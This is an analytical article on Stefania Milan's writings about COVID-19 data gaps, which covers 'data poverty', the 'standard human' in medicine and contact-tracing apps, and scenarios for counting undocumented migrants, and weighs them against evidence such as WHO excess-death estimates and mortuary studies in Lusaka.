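# Stefania Milan's critique of pandemic technology and the COVID-19 from the Margins project

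## Milan's pandemic writings and the ideas behind them

Stefania Milan is an Italian scholar of media and technology and professor of critical data studies at the University of Amsterdam. Between 2020 and 2022 she published essays and articles about the COVID-19 pandemic and co-edited a book on it, much of this with Emiliano Treré, a media scholar at Cardiff University. Governments were using case counts, phone apps and databases to guide their response. Milan argued that this left out people who did not appear in the data and people who differed from the user the technology was designed for, and that both groups got less protection and support as a result. Milan, Treré and Silvia Masiero, a scholar of information systems, gathered accounts of such exclusion from around the world in COVID-19 from the Margins, a multilingual blog, and in the book of the same name that grew out of it.

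### Milan's work before and after the pandemic

Milan took her doctorate at the European University Institute in 2009 and came to Amsterdam in 2015. There she led DATACTIVE, a research project funded by the European Research Council that ran until June 2021. It studied data activism, meaning how citizens and campaigners respond to mass data collection. Some resist it, for instance with technical fixes, and others use large data sets in their own campaigns. According to the project's last report to the EU, CORDIS's *Data activism*, the team held more than 250 interviews with human rights defenders, software developers and policy advocates.

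The undocumented farm workers and poor families in Milan's pandemic writings have far less say over the data that concern them than people with skills and a cause do. Her interest in them goes back to a side project. Milan and Treré recount in *Big Data from the South* that they brought about fifty academics and activists together for a day in Cartagena, Colombia, in July 2017. The meeting led to the Big Data from the South initiative, with a blog, conference panels and a special issue of a journal. By April 2022, Milan put its network at more than 400 researchers and practitioners.

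The pandemic blog grew out of this initiative. In a talk at the book's launch in March 2021, recorded as Berkman Klein Center's *COVID-19 from the Margins* (2021), Milan recalled that early accounts of the virus focused on China and then on Italy. The three editors, all Italians living abroad, noticed how much of the world was missing from these accounts.

Milan has held her present chair since 2022, according to Academia Europaea's *Stefania Milan*, a profile last revised in October 2025. When the University of Amsterdam (2022) announced the appointment, it described a new focus on "governance by data infrastructure", with thermal cameras, educational platforms and vaccination certificates as examples. Such systems monitor people or help officials make decisions, and Milan thinks they take over work that public administrations used to do. In her current project, DATAGOV (2025 to 2030), she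 studies the same issue in democracies after the pandemic, according to the International Panel on the Information Environment's profile *Stefania Milan*.

### The texts, 2020 to 2022

- April 2020: Milan and Treré (2020), in *A widening data divide*, called for a global alliance of experts to help developing countries build up their capacity to count.
- 28 April 2020: Pelizza, Lausberg and Milan (2020), in *The dilemma of making migrants visible to COVID-19 counting*, asked on what terms states could include undocumented migrants in their counts without exposing them to repression or deportation.
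- 4 May 2020: Milan, Treré and Masiero opened the blog, which the University of Amsterdam (2020) presented a week later as a platform for groups and regions that remained invisible to the counting.
- 8 June 2020: Di Salvo and Milan (2020), in *Four invisible enemies in the first pandemic of a "datafied society"*, warned, mainly from the Italian case, of blind trust in numbers, disinformation, online shaming of supposed rule-breakers and surveillance that people come to find normal.
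- 11 August 2020: Milan and Treré (2020), in *The Rise of the Data Poor*, gave the name "data poverty" to being absent from the data on which policy depends, and so from care and support.
- 20 October 2020: Milan (2020), in *Techno-solutionism and the standard human in the making of the COVID-19 pandemic*, argued that both medical research and pandemic technology rely on a partial image of the typical person, the "standard human".
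- 2021: Milan, Treré and Masiero (2021), in *COVID-19 from the Margins*, collected posts that the blog had received between May and October 2020.
- 2021: Pelizza, Milan and Lausberg (2021), in *Understanding migrants in COVID-19 counting*, developed the migrants commentary into a research article for the journal *Data & Policy*.
- 2022: Milan and Treré (2022), in *The Data Gaps of the Pandemic*, a chapter in a Bristol University Press volume, largely reprinted the August 2020 essay, down to its testing figures from May of that year.

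The October article is cited with two different dates. The journal *Big Data & Society* first published it on 20 October 2020, but DATACTIVE's *Techno-solutionism and the standard human in the making of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), a notice about the article, told readers to cite it as July 2020, and Academia Europaea's list of Milan's publications also gives July. The difference matters a little, because what anyone could know about the virus or about apps changed a good deal within three months in 2020.

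Most of these texts are essays and commentaries that draw on existing literature and cases reported by others. They do not measure how many people went without care, or how much worse those people fared than others. *The Rise of the Data Poor*, for example, lists thirty-six references. Twenty date from 2020, and these are largely press reports, online commentary and accounts by activists. Three come from the COVID-19 from the Margins blog. The *Data & Policy* article goes further. Its abstract, in DATACTIVE's *New article out*, describes a survey of what European countries did to count unregistered people, but the survey covers policies, not health outcomes. Masiero, Milan and Treré (2021) call their article, also titled *COVID-19 from the Margins*, theoretical and say they built it by combining three concepts already in the literature.

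Relying on reported cases was sensible in the spring and summer of 2020, when nobody had good data on the people missing from official counts. Such cases can establish that a kind of exclusion happened and suggest how, but they can't establish how often. The texts also draw on one another, so the repetition of a claim across several of them adds little evidence for it.

### Datafication, the margins and the Souths

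Datafication means turning people and activities into data that institutions and companies act on. For example, a person who crosses a European border without papers becomes an entry in a biometric database, and officials then deal with the entry. A "datafied society" is organised around this practice. Di Salvo and Milan write that phones, bank cards, clinics and street cameras all produce data, and that much of it ends up in private hands even where the state seems to be in charge, because firms such as Accenture, IBM and Microsoft run the servers of public offices.

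The word "margins" comes from Clemencia Rodríguez, a Colombian scholar of citizen media. She uses it as shorthand for unequal power, where some people have less access to material resources and to the means of being heard, and so to public debate. Milan and Treré add that this inequality is more severe in a datafied society, where public debate depends on producing, trading and processing data. Margins in this sense can be anywhere. A sex worker in Amsterdam left out of a recovery plan is at the margins, and so is a village in a country with few test kits.

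In *Big Data from the South(s)*, Milan and Treré (2019) use the plural "Souths" because they want a term wider than "Global South", the usual name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. For them, there is a South wherever people suffer discrimination or resist injustice, including in rich countries. The term can therefore cover both an undocumented worker in Italy and a family in rural Peru, without treating poor countries as all alike.

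In a note to the article, the two acknowledge that such a broad definition risks drawing false equivalences and blending distinct experiences of oppression into one. They also write that the South is not necessarily different, that processes seen in the North often recur there unchanged, and that researchers should investigate differences rather than assume them. Another problem is that the definition combines suffering discrimination with resisting it. Many people who suffer discrimination do not or cannot resist, and a project that looks for creativity and resistance at the margins may find organised groups more easily than isolated people.

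The emphasis on resistance reflects the strong influence of Latin American thought on the initiative, which Milan and Treré revisited in *Against decolonial reductionism* (2024). One source is Jesús Martín-Barbero, a Spanish-Colombian philosopher who shifted the study of media from broadcasters and newspapers to what people do with them in bars, squares and homes. Milan and Treré proposed the same shift for the study of data. For this reason, after listing the people left out of the numbers, *The Rise of the Data Poor* discusses women's collectives distributing food and medicine in Mexico and Chinese activists who recorded the epidemic on GitHub, a software-sharing site, to get round censorship. Another source is decolonial thinking, which holds that the hierarchies of colonial rule outlived the colonies and still shape whose knowledge counts.

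The charge of data universalism comes from this background. Data universalism is the assumption that datafication works the same way and has the same effects everywhere. The idea extends the work of Anita Say Chan, who studied attempts to bring digital networks to Peru and criticised what she called digital universalism. In *Data Journalism, Digital Universalism and Innovation in the Periphery*, Chan objects that digital universalism draws attention to supposed centres of innovation and away from what happens elsewhere.

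In 2019, Milan and Treré said that even scholars critical of big data took wealthy democracies, with their courts, parliaments and long habits of civil rights, as their standard case. A researcher in such a country may assume, for example, that the privacy danger of a state database is being in it. In the 2021 book, Milan and colleagues object that the popular theory of "data colonialism", which likens the extraction of personal data to the seizure of land, seems to treat staying invisible to the state as the first right to protect. For someone who depends on a state register for food or medicine, being left out can be more harmful than being recorded.

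By April 2020, Milan's criticism had shifted from theories to policies. In *A widening data divide*, Milan and Treré feared that governments without reliable figures would import epidemic models from other countries and base their own measures on them. They argued that this borrowing wrongly assumes the problem takes the same form everywhere, and that it is likely to create more problems than it solves. This claim is more practical than the one about scholarship and easier to check, by comparing whether borrowed models or measures did worse than local ones. Milan and Treré also noted that several countries of the Global South had contained the virus faster than many in the North, thanks to long experience with disasters. Even in the cases they discussed, then, missing data did not always accompany a poor response.

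### Techno-solutionism

The title of the October article begins with "techno-solutionism", which here means treating a complex social problem as one that technology alone can solve. Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, popularized the term "solutionism" in his book *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), which attacked the habit of recasting complex social situations as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions". Schüll's May 2013 interview with him, *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, shows that public health was among the fields he had in mind from the start.

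Suppose infections are high in a district where people share rooms and lose their wages if they stay at home. A solutionist asks how to notify them faster that they have met an infected person. The notifications may work perfectly but change little, because the people who get them cannot afford to isolate. Morozov objects that would-be improvers take only a superficial interest in the activity they want to improve, and that their remedies may do more damage than the original problem.

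He also calls the term "unabashedly pejorative", so it needs to be used with some care. Calling an app techno-solutionist criticizes the thinking behind it, but only evidence about infections can show whether the app prevented any. An app that its promoters oversold may still do some good alongside sick pay and human contact tracers.

### What a count does

Milan's pandemic texts also borrow an idea from the sociology of quantification, the study of how societies come to rely on numbers. The idea is that a count both describes a problem and shapes what people do about it. The sociologists Thomas Osborne and Nikolas Rose describe numbers as "both representation and intervention", a phrase that Milan and Treré apply to the pandemic.

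Two imaginary towns of the same size each have 1,000 infected people. The first tests anyone with a cough and finds 600 of them. The second has few kits, tests only patients who reach the hospital, and finds 60. On the evening news, the first town's outbreak looks ten times as large, even though both towns counted their positive tests honestly and correctly. If the health ministry sends nurses and masks in proportion to confirmed cases, the first town gets ten times as much. If it sends test kits by the same rule, next week's figures will be even further apart. Meanwhile, people in the second town go out because they see a low number.

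Real counts in 2020 had this weakness in several forms. Milan and Treré noted in their April essay that countries counted differently and often did not make the differences clear. Pelizza and colleagues pointed to the largely uncounted deaths in Europe's care homes and to people who died at home and never entered official statistics.

The essays draw on the historian of science Theodore Porter's idea of "mechanical objectivity" to explain why such figures still carry so much authority. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Porter used the term for objectivity that comes from following fixed rules, so that the result does not depend on the judgment of whoever applies them. Two clerks with the same test results, for example, will report the same case count. This makes the count easier to defend in public than a nurse's impression that the migrant hostel is full of sick people. But the rules cover only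 how results are added up, not who gets tested, so a count can follow them exactly and still leave out sick people in the hostel who were never tested.

Milan and Treré sometimes state the idea very strongly, as in their April essay, where they call numbers the condition of the problem's existence and write that "what gets counted exists". Their sentence continues "in both state policies and people's imaginaries", and this narrower claim is plausible, because officials and donors find it hard to act on an outbreak without a figure. Taken literally, the broader claim is false, since a virus spreads among people whom nobody tests. The sociology of numbers does not show how often a missing figure meant missing help, which requires evidence from particular countries and programmes.

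Di Salvo and Milan grant that people are right to see counting as useful against the virus, and that a return to concrete facts could do good after years of campaigns against vaccination. They object to numbers being used without context to justify decisions for whole countries. The texts differ on the remedy. In April 2020 Milan and Treré wanted more and better counting in poor countries. By October Milan was asking for room for "distinct ways of being and knowing", and her keywords include "pluriverse", the anthropologist Arturo Escobar's term for a world with room for many ways of living and knowing. These aims are compatible up to a point. A ministry dividing vaccines among districts will still need some figure for each district, and what a nurse or a village council knows can correct that figure more easily than it can replace it.

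## How missing data leads to missing care

Data poverty begins when nobody tests a sick person or registers a death, so the case or death is missing from the figures. Officials and donors who rely on those figures see no problem and send no help. Milan and Treré summarize this as "no data = no problem". When Milan and colleagues launched their book in March 2021, she added that people who see no problem feel no empathy, and that without empathy there is no aid and no vaccine.

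The early steps are true almost by definition, since an untested patient cannot appear in a count of positive tests. The step from a missing figure to a missing problem is more doubtful, as the essay's own example of Brazil shows. Brazil had figures, but President Jair Bolsonaro ignored them and dismissed the pandemic as "hysteria" while the death toll was rising. A missing figure can also cause alarm. Global Citizen reported that the World Health Organization (WHO) warned African governments of a "silent epidemic" unless they tested far more people. "No data = no problem" fits a newspaper reader looking at a map of cases better than it fits an epidemiologist, who knows that people in a blank area may not have been tested.

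### Weak statistics and hidden people

Milan and Treré use the term for two situations. In one, a poor country's government cannot produce reliable population statistics and has too few test kits and clinics. They expect the worst results where such a country also lacks a nationwide health system, as in much of sub-Saharan Africa.

The other kind of gap can arise anywhere, even in countries with good statistics offices. Undocumented migrants, homeless people and sex workers are missing from the figures of states that count almost everyone else. In ordinary times, being uncounted often helps them, according to the essay, because it lets them earn a living through informal or illegal work. In 2020, it meant that recovery plans typically left out sex workers, and that unemployment schemes often did not count people from the shadow economy who could no longer work. Fear, stigma and criminal law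 also kept many from asking for care.

"Data poverty" is a useful name for the result that both cases share, but it's not obvious that one concept can cover them, because their causes and remedies differ. A health ministry without test kits can't count people it wants to count, while an undocumented worker may not want to be counted. More kits and statisticians would help the ministry but could put the worker in danger. The law also excludes some people regardless of the data. Pelizza and colleagues mention that a US relief act in 2020 extended testing to people eligible for Medicaid, the public insurance for those on low incomes, even if they were uninsured, but not to undocumented migrants. American lawmakers knew that these migrants existed, and a perfect count would not have entitled them to testing.

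The concept identifies something that older ones missed. In 2012, the US-based technology scholars danah boyd and Kate Crawford contrasted the "Big Data rich" with those who lack access to large data sets, such as a university that can't afford a social media archive. Mark Andrejevic, a media scholar, described a "big data divide" between those who collect and mine data and those whose data they collect. The data poor of 2020 have a more basic problem, because the institutions that provide care have no record of them.

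Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's theory of data colonialism concerns the opposite harm, being recorded. A woman can suffer both harms if a phone company sells her location while her local clinic has no file on her. At the launch of Milan and colleagues' book, Treré called data colonialism a great concept for some processes, but said that inequality and poverty described the book's cases better. On that reading, the two ideas complement each other.

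### Borrowed models and copied lockdowns

The economist Wim Naudé and the engineer Ricardo Vinuesa found signs that countries were borrowing figures from one another, as Milan and Treré had feared. Their paper, *Data deprivations, data gaps and digital divides*, explains why one country's figures can mislead another. In March 2020 about 8.6 per cent of confirmed patients died in Italy, against 1.1 per cent in South Korea, but Italy's population is much older. A country with a younger population that used the Italian figure would have expected far too many deaths.

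Lockdowns also spread from country to country, with almost every other government following China, Italy and Britain. Zimbabwe extended its lockdown indefinitely when it had reported 46 cases and four deaths, although by one account 90 per cent of its people had no job. Naudé and Vinuesa also cite a comparison of 30 sub-Saharan countries in which some of those least prepared for a lockdown, including Sierra Leone and Uganda, imposed the strictest ones.

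This supports the warning about imported measures, but it doesn't show that better local data would have changed the decision. Britain, which has excellent statistics, also changed course based on an uncertain forecast, because nobody yet knew the basic facts about the virus. Zimbabwe is also a poor example of "no data = no problem". Its government had counted very few cases but reacted drastically, and the lockdown then hurt people who lived from day to day.

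### How many African countries could test

The essay's main figure for weak testing, from the WHO's Regional Office for Africa, is that two countries could test when the outbreak began and 44 could by mid-May 2020. In the talk recorded by Milan and colleagues, the first figure was given as two "out of the 57" countries on the continent. That total is wrong, since the United Nations has 54 African members and the WHO's African Region, which leaves out Egypt and some others, had 47. Pulse Uganda carried a WHO statement with the right total, in which 45 of 47 countries could test, and WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Situation reports, WHO African Region COVID 19* later gave the figure as all 47.

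The age of the figures matters more than the slip. ReliefWeb's *More than 20 African countries can now test for coronavirus disease* (2020), a WHO announcement of 20 February, already put the number of African countries able to test at 24. Two weeks earlier, only laboratories in South Africa and Senegal could test, so the figure of two describes early February, before anyone had confirmed a case in Africa. The figure of 44 is also older than the essay suggests. It appears in Ripples Nigeria's *44 African nations now have capacity for COVID-19 testing*, published when the continent had 18,000 known cases, a total it passed in April 2020. When Milan used the figure of two in March 2021 to explain why vaccines were not reaching Africa, it was more than a year out of date.

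A country that is able to test may still test few people. A country with one working laboratory in its capital is on the WHO's list, but that laboratory does little for a village two days away. Medical Xpress (2020) reported in April that African countries had carried out fewer than 500,000 tests in two months, for more than a billion people. John Nkengasong, then head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, put the rate at 325 people tested per million. This rate is much stronger evidence for the argument than the list of countries.

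### Deaths that nobody counted

In 2020 Milan and Treré could only suspect how much the official figures missed. Researchers have since estimated the undercount from excess deaths, which are the deaths from all causes in a period minus those expected without the pandemic. The method doesn't depend on testing or on the cause of death a doctor records. If a country normally has 100,000 deaths a year and then has 120,000, the excess is 20,000.

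In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimated 14.83 million excess deaths worldwide across 2020 and 2021 (range 13.23 to 16.58 million). Governments had reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths. In the African Region, estimated excess deaths were about eight times the reported COVID-19 deaths.

The data gap affects this estimate too. Monthly national death counts existed for 51 of 53 countries in the WHO's European Region but only 6 of 47 in the African Region. For countries without any counts, the team used a statistical model to predict deaths from factors such as reported COVID-19 deaths, the share of positive tests, lockdown rules and income. Msemburi and colleagues call the results for sub-Saharan Africa the least robust. In African countries with better data, the ratio of excess to reported deaths ranged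 from about 1 in Tunisia to 2.62 in South Africa and over 20 in Algeria, so an average of eight is possible but far from certain. *Risk factors for mortality in COVID-19 patients in sub-Saharan Africa* cites a different model, which estimated true deaths in the region at only three times the reported number.

A region with a large undercount could also have a relatively small rise in deaths. Excess deaths were about 8 per cent of the number expected in normal times in the African Region, 17 per cent in Europe and 22 per cent in the Americas. If these estimates are roughly right, many people died even in countries that counted deaths well.

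Direct evidence comes from tests of the dead in Lusaka, the capital of Zambia. About 80 per cent of the city's dead, rich and poor, pass through the morgue of the University Teaching Hospital. Between January and June 2021, Gill, Mwananyanda and colleagues (2022), in *What is the prevalence of COVID-19 detection by PCR among deceased individuals*, took nasal swabs from 1,118 bodies, nearly a fifth of the deaths registered in the city in that period. They sampled hospital deaths more heavily than deaths elsewhere and adjusted the results for this. Of the 1,116 usable samples, 32 per cent contained the virus.

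Hardly any of these infections had reached the official count. Only 25 of the 327 people who tested positive after death were known to have had the virus while alive. Hospital staff had tested about half of those who died in their care, but the team could find a test for only ten of the 544 people who died outside medical care. Roughly four infected people died in the community for every one who died in a hospital or clinic, and their deaths clustered in the poor, crowded districts at the edge of the city. Hines, Kapombe and colleagues (2024) ran a separate programme at the same mortuary. In *COVID-19 mortality sentinel surveillance at a tertiary referral hospital in Lusaka, Zambia*, they also blame limited testing and incomplete death registration for the likely undercount.

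A positive swab does not prove that the virus killed someone. Gill and colleagues were able to judge the cause of death for 219 infected adults, using medical files and interviews with relatives, and thought COVID-19 was the probable or possible cause in 71 per cent of them. They suspect that in young children who died, the infection was mostly a coincidence. The findings also come from a single city. But even if the virus had killed only half of the infected people who died, the official figures would have missed most of the deaths it caused.

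Uncounted infections are a weaker sign of neglect than uncounted deaths. A population survey in Zambia, cited in *Characteristics of cases and deaths arising from SARS-CoV-2 infection in Zambia*, found 92 times as many infections as the official count, perhaps because many infected people had no symptoms. Those people needed no treatment, though a test might have kept them from infecting others.

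### Did missing data cause the neglect?

The Lusaka study firmly supports the first part of the argument, that without tests there is no figure. It also suggests that missing care can lead to missing data. Most of the uncounted dead had died at home or elsewhere outside medical care, and people got tested in hospitals. Better data might have brought help to their districts later, but the study did not examine what officials did with the figures.

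Poverty could explain both the missing data and the missing care. A district without a clinic has nobody to treat patients or report cases. In a chapter of the book edited by Milan and colleagues, the media scholars Silvio Waisbord and María Soledad Segura write that Latin American states have largely lacked the political will and the resources "to know and act" on health. Lacking these could lead to both poor record-keeping and poor care, without either causing the other.

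Milan and Treré say that the inequalities behind data poverty are older than the datafied society and "possibly worsened" by policymakers' reliance on data. Naudé and Vinuesa argue that a lack of data is a by-product of unequal development and then makes a crisis more unequal. They add that more data does not guarantee better outcomes. When officials in Bangalore digitised twenty million land records to help small farmers, existing elites made better use of the records than the farmers did.

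To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare districts that were equally poor and equally sick but not equally well counted. If the better-counted districts received more nurses or oxygen, missing data did harm of its own. Neither the WHO estimates nor the Lusaka studies include that comparison. The extra harm is most likely where officials share out supplies by confirmed cases, or pay relief only to people on a register, because missing records then directly reduce what people receive. It is much less likely for vaccines in early 2021, which Milan put at the end of the chain, because rich countries had bought most of the first doses in advance and fuller African case counts would hardly have changed who got them first.

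### Four ways of counting a farm worker

For people without papers, more counting brings a danger that a village short of test kits does not face. A hospital record can help a doctor treat a migrant, and it can help the police find him. Pelizza and colleagues conclude that staying wholly invisible is neither fair nor workable in a pandemic, and ask what kind of visibility would be just. They judge a system by four criteria:

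- the type of data it collects, and how;
- the purpose for which it collects them;
- its interoperability, meaning how easily other organisations' systems can exchange data with it;
- how long it stores the data, and on what conditions.

The criteria affect one another. A date of birth means different things to a doctor and a border guard, and connecting their systems more closely increases the risk of scope creep, the use of data for purposes other than the original one. The article combines the criteria to produce four scenarios.

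| Scenario | Data collected | Users and purpose | Interoperability | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | Medical | Health workers only, for diagnosis, treatment and tracing | Low | Until the pandemic ends |
| Creeping | Medical | Health workers at first, later also the police | Medium | Long, under security rules |
| Pragmatist | Medical and labour | Health and labour authorities and employers, to catch infections early and keep key industries running | High | Until the health and economic emergency ends |
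| De facto inclusion | Medical, labour, welfare, bank and rental | Each agency for its own task, to give access to services and civil rights and to inform policy | Low | Varies, but long for policymaking |

In their earlier commentary, Pelizza and colleagues cite an estimate that 200,000 undocumented farm workers in Italy lived in cramped settlements without running water. Under the minimalist scenario, a medical team would go to the settlement of an undocumented tomato picker in southern Italy to test and treat him, because waiting for him to come to a hospital would fail, as it did with migrant workers in Singapore. Only health workers would see his file, and they would delete it when the pandemic was over. He would be safe from the police, but he would lose his wages while he was ill.

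In the creeping scenario, the picker gets the same test from the same team. A year later the police ask for the file, or their computers receive it automatically, and he faces deportation. The article's claim that this scenario deals with the medical side of the problem seems too generous, because many pickers will hide when the team arrives if they suspect where the files go. The state will then have neither healthy workers nor good data.

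Under the pragmatist scenario, officials match an undocumented picker's test result with a record of where he works. The farmer learns that he is infected and sends him away before he infects the rest of the crew, which protects the harvest and perhaps the other pickers. The article gives Italy as an example, where the agriculture minister proposed a register of farm labour and the state gave temporary work permits to some of an estimated 600,000 undocumented immigrants. Pelizza and colleagues insist that such a scheme works only if the police stay out of it. But the farmer is also a risk, because he now holds medical information about a man who can hardly take him to court, and he can go back to hiring the man without papers once the emergency ends.

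De facto inclusion would give the picker most of a citizen's civil rights without citizenship. He could see a doctor, claim sick pay, open a bank account and sign a lease. Each agency would see only the data it needs, so the job centre could look up his work history but not his test results. Pelizza and colleagues prefer this scenario because it is the only one that also addresses the social harm of invisibility. They hope, for example, that migrants' presence in hospital wards would end the myth that they are immune.

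It is clearly the best of the four for the picker himself, but the article's example would not have covered him. Portugal opened its health service, welfare benefits, bank accounts, and work and rental contracts to foreigners with pending applications, who were already known to the state. A man who has never applied for anything is a harder case, legally and politically.

The article admits that this scenario is also the hardest to carry out, since officials would have to collect data from scattered sources at several points in time. It suggests repositories, such as blockchains, where each person decides who may see what. Blockchains are shared ledgers whose past entries are very hard to remove, so they are an odd choice given that the article also demands the right to be deleted from any database.

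A more serious problem is how to combine so much data while exchanging so little of it. Pelizza and colleagues want health departments to be able to match medical, work and rental records to find out which jobs and homes put people at risk. This requires linking the picker's files through a shared name or number. After that, only rules keep the police from using the same link, and a later government can change the rules. The article notes that the European Union is investing heavily in connecting its databases on borders and migration. Collecting five kinds of data is also hard to reconcile with the principle of data minimisation, which the article endorses and which allows only what is necessary.

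Naudé and Vinuesa list poor interoperability among the failures of the pandemic, but they mainly mean open data sets that researchers could not combine because each country defined and formatted its figures differently. Two ministries can agree on how to count cases without exchanging individual records. Collecting totals instead of individual records would also ease part of the migrants' dilemma. A team could test a random sample of people in the settlement without writing down names, then report the share infected. The health ministry would have the figure it needs to send doctors and masks, and the police would have no names to search. The four scenarios leave out this option because they all concern individual records.

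An anonymous survey isn't enough to get the picker's wages paid while he is ill, because some office has to know who he is. But his main problem is that he has no legal claim to the money. At the end of their article, Pelizza and colleagues suggest opening critical services to all residents, whatever their migratory status. If Italy did that, he could use a medical file and proof of his earnings to get much of what de facto inclusion is meant to provide.

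## The "standard human" and contact-tracing apps

Someone can appear in every official register and still get little from a pandemic measure because its designers had a different sort of person in mind. Milan called that imagined person the "standard human" in her October 2020 article. In the abstract, she argues that this image shapes both medical research, which relies too heavily on "whiteness" in laboratory testing, and consumer technology meant to reduce the pandemic's social harm, which suffers from techno-solutionism. She traces both problems to a distorted picture of society that overlooks difference and inequality, and says designers should instead start from plurality and from the ways people depend on one another. The abstract names no particular product, but Milan lists "contact tracing" among the keywords, so contact-tracing apps are a fair test of her argument.

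The two failures are less alike than their shared name suggests. A device tested on too narrow a group can harm patients it is used on, whereas an app that needs a recent phone does nothing for people without one. It is also hard to prove that the failures have a common cause, because that depends on what the designers believed, and they may have known whom they were leaving out.

### Whose bodies medicine studies

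Milan and Treré had outlined the medical part of this argument in April 2020, in a passage headed "Disease and Whiteness" that Milan and colleagues reprinted in their book. They write that epidemiology and pharmacogenetics, the study of how genes affect people's response to drugs, rely largely on white participants. COVID-19 was a slight exception, because doctors first identified it in China.

The passage combines two complaints from older literature. Richard Tutton wrote about the dominance of white participants in genetics, and Carles Muntaner about epidemiologists' reluctance to consider social causes such as racial exploitation. Recruiting more varied volunteers would address only the first complaint. For example, if Black bus drivers catch a virus more often because of their jobs, a perfectly representative drug trial will not protect them.

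Milan and Treré give no example of a COVID-19 patient harmed in this way, but a study published that December in the *New England Journal of Medicine* provides a good one. Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared pulse oximeter readings with blood tests in US hospitals. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood from the light that passes through. Readings of 92 to 96 per cent seem fairly safe, but in one hospital's data the true level was below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of such readings from Black patients and 3.6 per cent of those from white patients. During the pandemic, doctors used these devices to help decide who needed oxygen or a hospital bed.

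In 2013, US Food and Drug Administration guidance asked manufacturers to test an oximeter on at least ten people, at least two of them with dark skin. In January 2025 the agency proposed raising the number to at least 150, with a wide range of skin tones. This strongly supports the claim that medicine can build a partial image of the body into its tools. It fits less well with the idea that nobody considered other bodies, because researchers had reported the error in Black patients as early as 1990, and the regulator knew that skin colour mattered but asked for too little evidence about it.

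### From a bus ride to two weeks at home

In his chapter of the book edited by Milan and colleagues, the computer scientist Javier Sánchez-Monedero explains how the apps work. He describes a system that European privacy researchers designed and that Google and Apple used as a model for their own.

Suppose an infected cleaner sits next to an office worker on a bus. Both phones send out random codes by Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and store the codes they receive. The codes change often, so nobody can use them to track a phone. This exchange requires two suitable phones, but Sánchez-Monedero cites an April 2020 report that two billion smartphones in use lacked the necessary technology and another 1.5 billion people had simpler phones. Most of the incompatible phones belonged to older people and people on low incomes.

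The office worker falls ill, gets a test and enters the positive result. Her phone then uploads the codes it has sent out. The cleaner's phone regularly downloads the codes of infected people and compares them with the codes it has stored. If any match, it estimates the risk from how long the two phones were close together. The comparison happens on his phone, so the authorities don't learn whom she met. In a centralised system, phones instead send information about encounters to a server run by the authorities.

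All this depends on her getting a test quickly. The estimate is also crude, since Bluetooth can't detect whether the two wore masks, and it may record contact between neighbours on either side of a wall who haven't met for weeks.

Finally, the cleaner gets a warning and is supposed to stay at home, which he may not be able to afford, while the office worker can perhaps work from her kitchen. The app treats them identically. The idea of a standard human is most useful here because it draws attention to what a user must already have for the warning to do any good.

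Singapore's contact-tracing app was celebrated, but according to Sánchez-Monedero, only one in six people had installed it, and it worked properly only if the phone was unlocked with the app open on the screen. The country went into lockdown in April 2020 after the virus spread among migrant workers in crowded housing. *Tech-Based States of Emergency*, a blog post from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), applies Milan's term "standard human" to the app and adds that the standard human tends to resemble those in power. But better software would have done little to protect the migrant workers, who needed less crowded housing.

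The Oxford epidemiologist Luca Ferretti and colleagues, whose modelling in *Science* helped persuade governments to build apps, wrote that people on low incomes have limited capacity to stay at home, and used this as an argument against lockdowns. The designers' ignorance therefore does not explain much here either. Sánchez-Monedero finds it paradoxical that the alternative Ferretti and colleagues proposed required an up-to-date smartphone. It also required staying at home, though for fewer people.

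### Italy's app and the 60 per cent

In June 2020, Di Salvo and Milan granted that Immuni, Italy's contact-tracing app, was voluntary and far less invasive than others. But they doubted it would work and objected that the Italian parliament had not debated it. They also rejected the idea that people had to choose between privacy and public health, and asked for a guarantee that governments would dismantle the apps after the emergency.

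Di Salvo and Milan wrote that at least 60 per cent of Italians would have to download Immuni for it to function "in a meaningful way", and that even Facebook and WhatsApp struggle to reach that share. The figure came from the Oxford modellers. In April 2020 Christophe Fraser, one of the team, said that an app could stop the epidemic if about 60 per cent of the population used it, and that a smaller share would still reduce cases and deaths. Di Salvo and Milan thus turned an estimate of what it would take to end the epidemic with an app into a minimum for the app to be of any use.

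Even the original figure depended on favourable conditions. According to Sánchez-Monedero, Ferretti and colleagues' model assumes that each infected person would infect two others without intervention. In the model, isolating 60 per cent of people with symptoms and 60 per cent of their contacts stops the epidemic only if they are isolated immediately. With a one-day delay, the share of people with symptoms who must be isolated rises to 80 per cent. With a three-day delay, the app can only slow the spread. In May 2020, Sánchez-Monedero thought Spain could not act that quickly because it had too few tests and contact tracers.

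Simple arithmetic shows why there is no sharp threshold. An app records an encounter only if both people use it. If a share *p* of the population does so, and users are spread evenly, the share of encounters it covers is

*p* × *p* = *p*².

If 60 per cent of people use the app, both people have it in 36 per cent of encounters. If 30 per cent use it, that falls to 9 per cent. The critics were right to worry about low uptake, because the benefit shrinks faster than uptake does, but it doesn't disappear just below 60 per cent.

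Most contact-tracing apps were out of use by 2024, so the fear that they would become permanent has mostly not come true. Sánchez-Monedero had warned that surveillance systems are almost never temporary. His example was EURODAC, a European database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. It began in 2003 only to stop people from applying for asylum in several countries, but police and deportation officers later used it too.

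### Weak states and compulsory apps

Waisbord and Segura raise a different doubt in their chapter of the book, on Latin America. Many governments in the region launched apps, they note, and privacy advocates feared mass surveillance. They regard that fear as legitimate but think that states with so little capacity to act on health could not carry out such plans. Phone coverage was also patchy, and older phones were common. The chapter's estimate that 65 to 85 per cent of households in most countries had a mobile phone is poor evidence, though, because it dates from 2010.

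Apps run by weak states could still do harm. One in the Argentine province of San Luis leaked national identity documents, including photographs. These states were also capable of some kinds of surveillance. Waisbord and Segura write that Colombia, Mexico and Guatemala had recently expanded their ability to spy on critics such as journalists and human rights activists. A government that can tap a reporter's phone may still be unable to get tests to a village, where the lack of tests matters more than the app's design.

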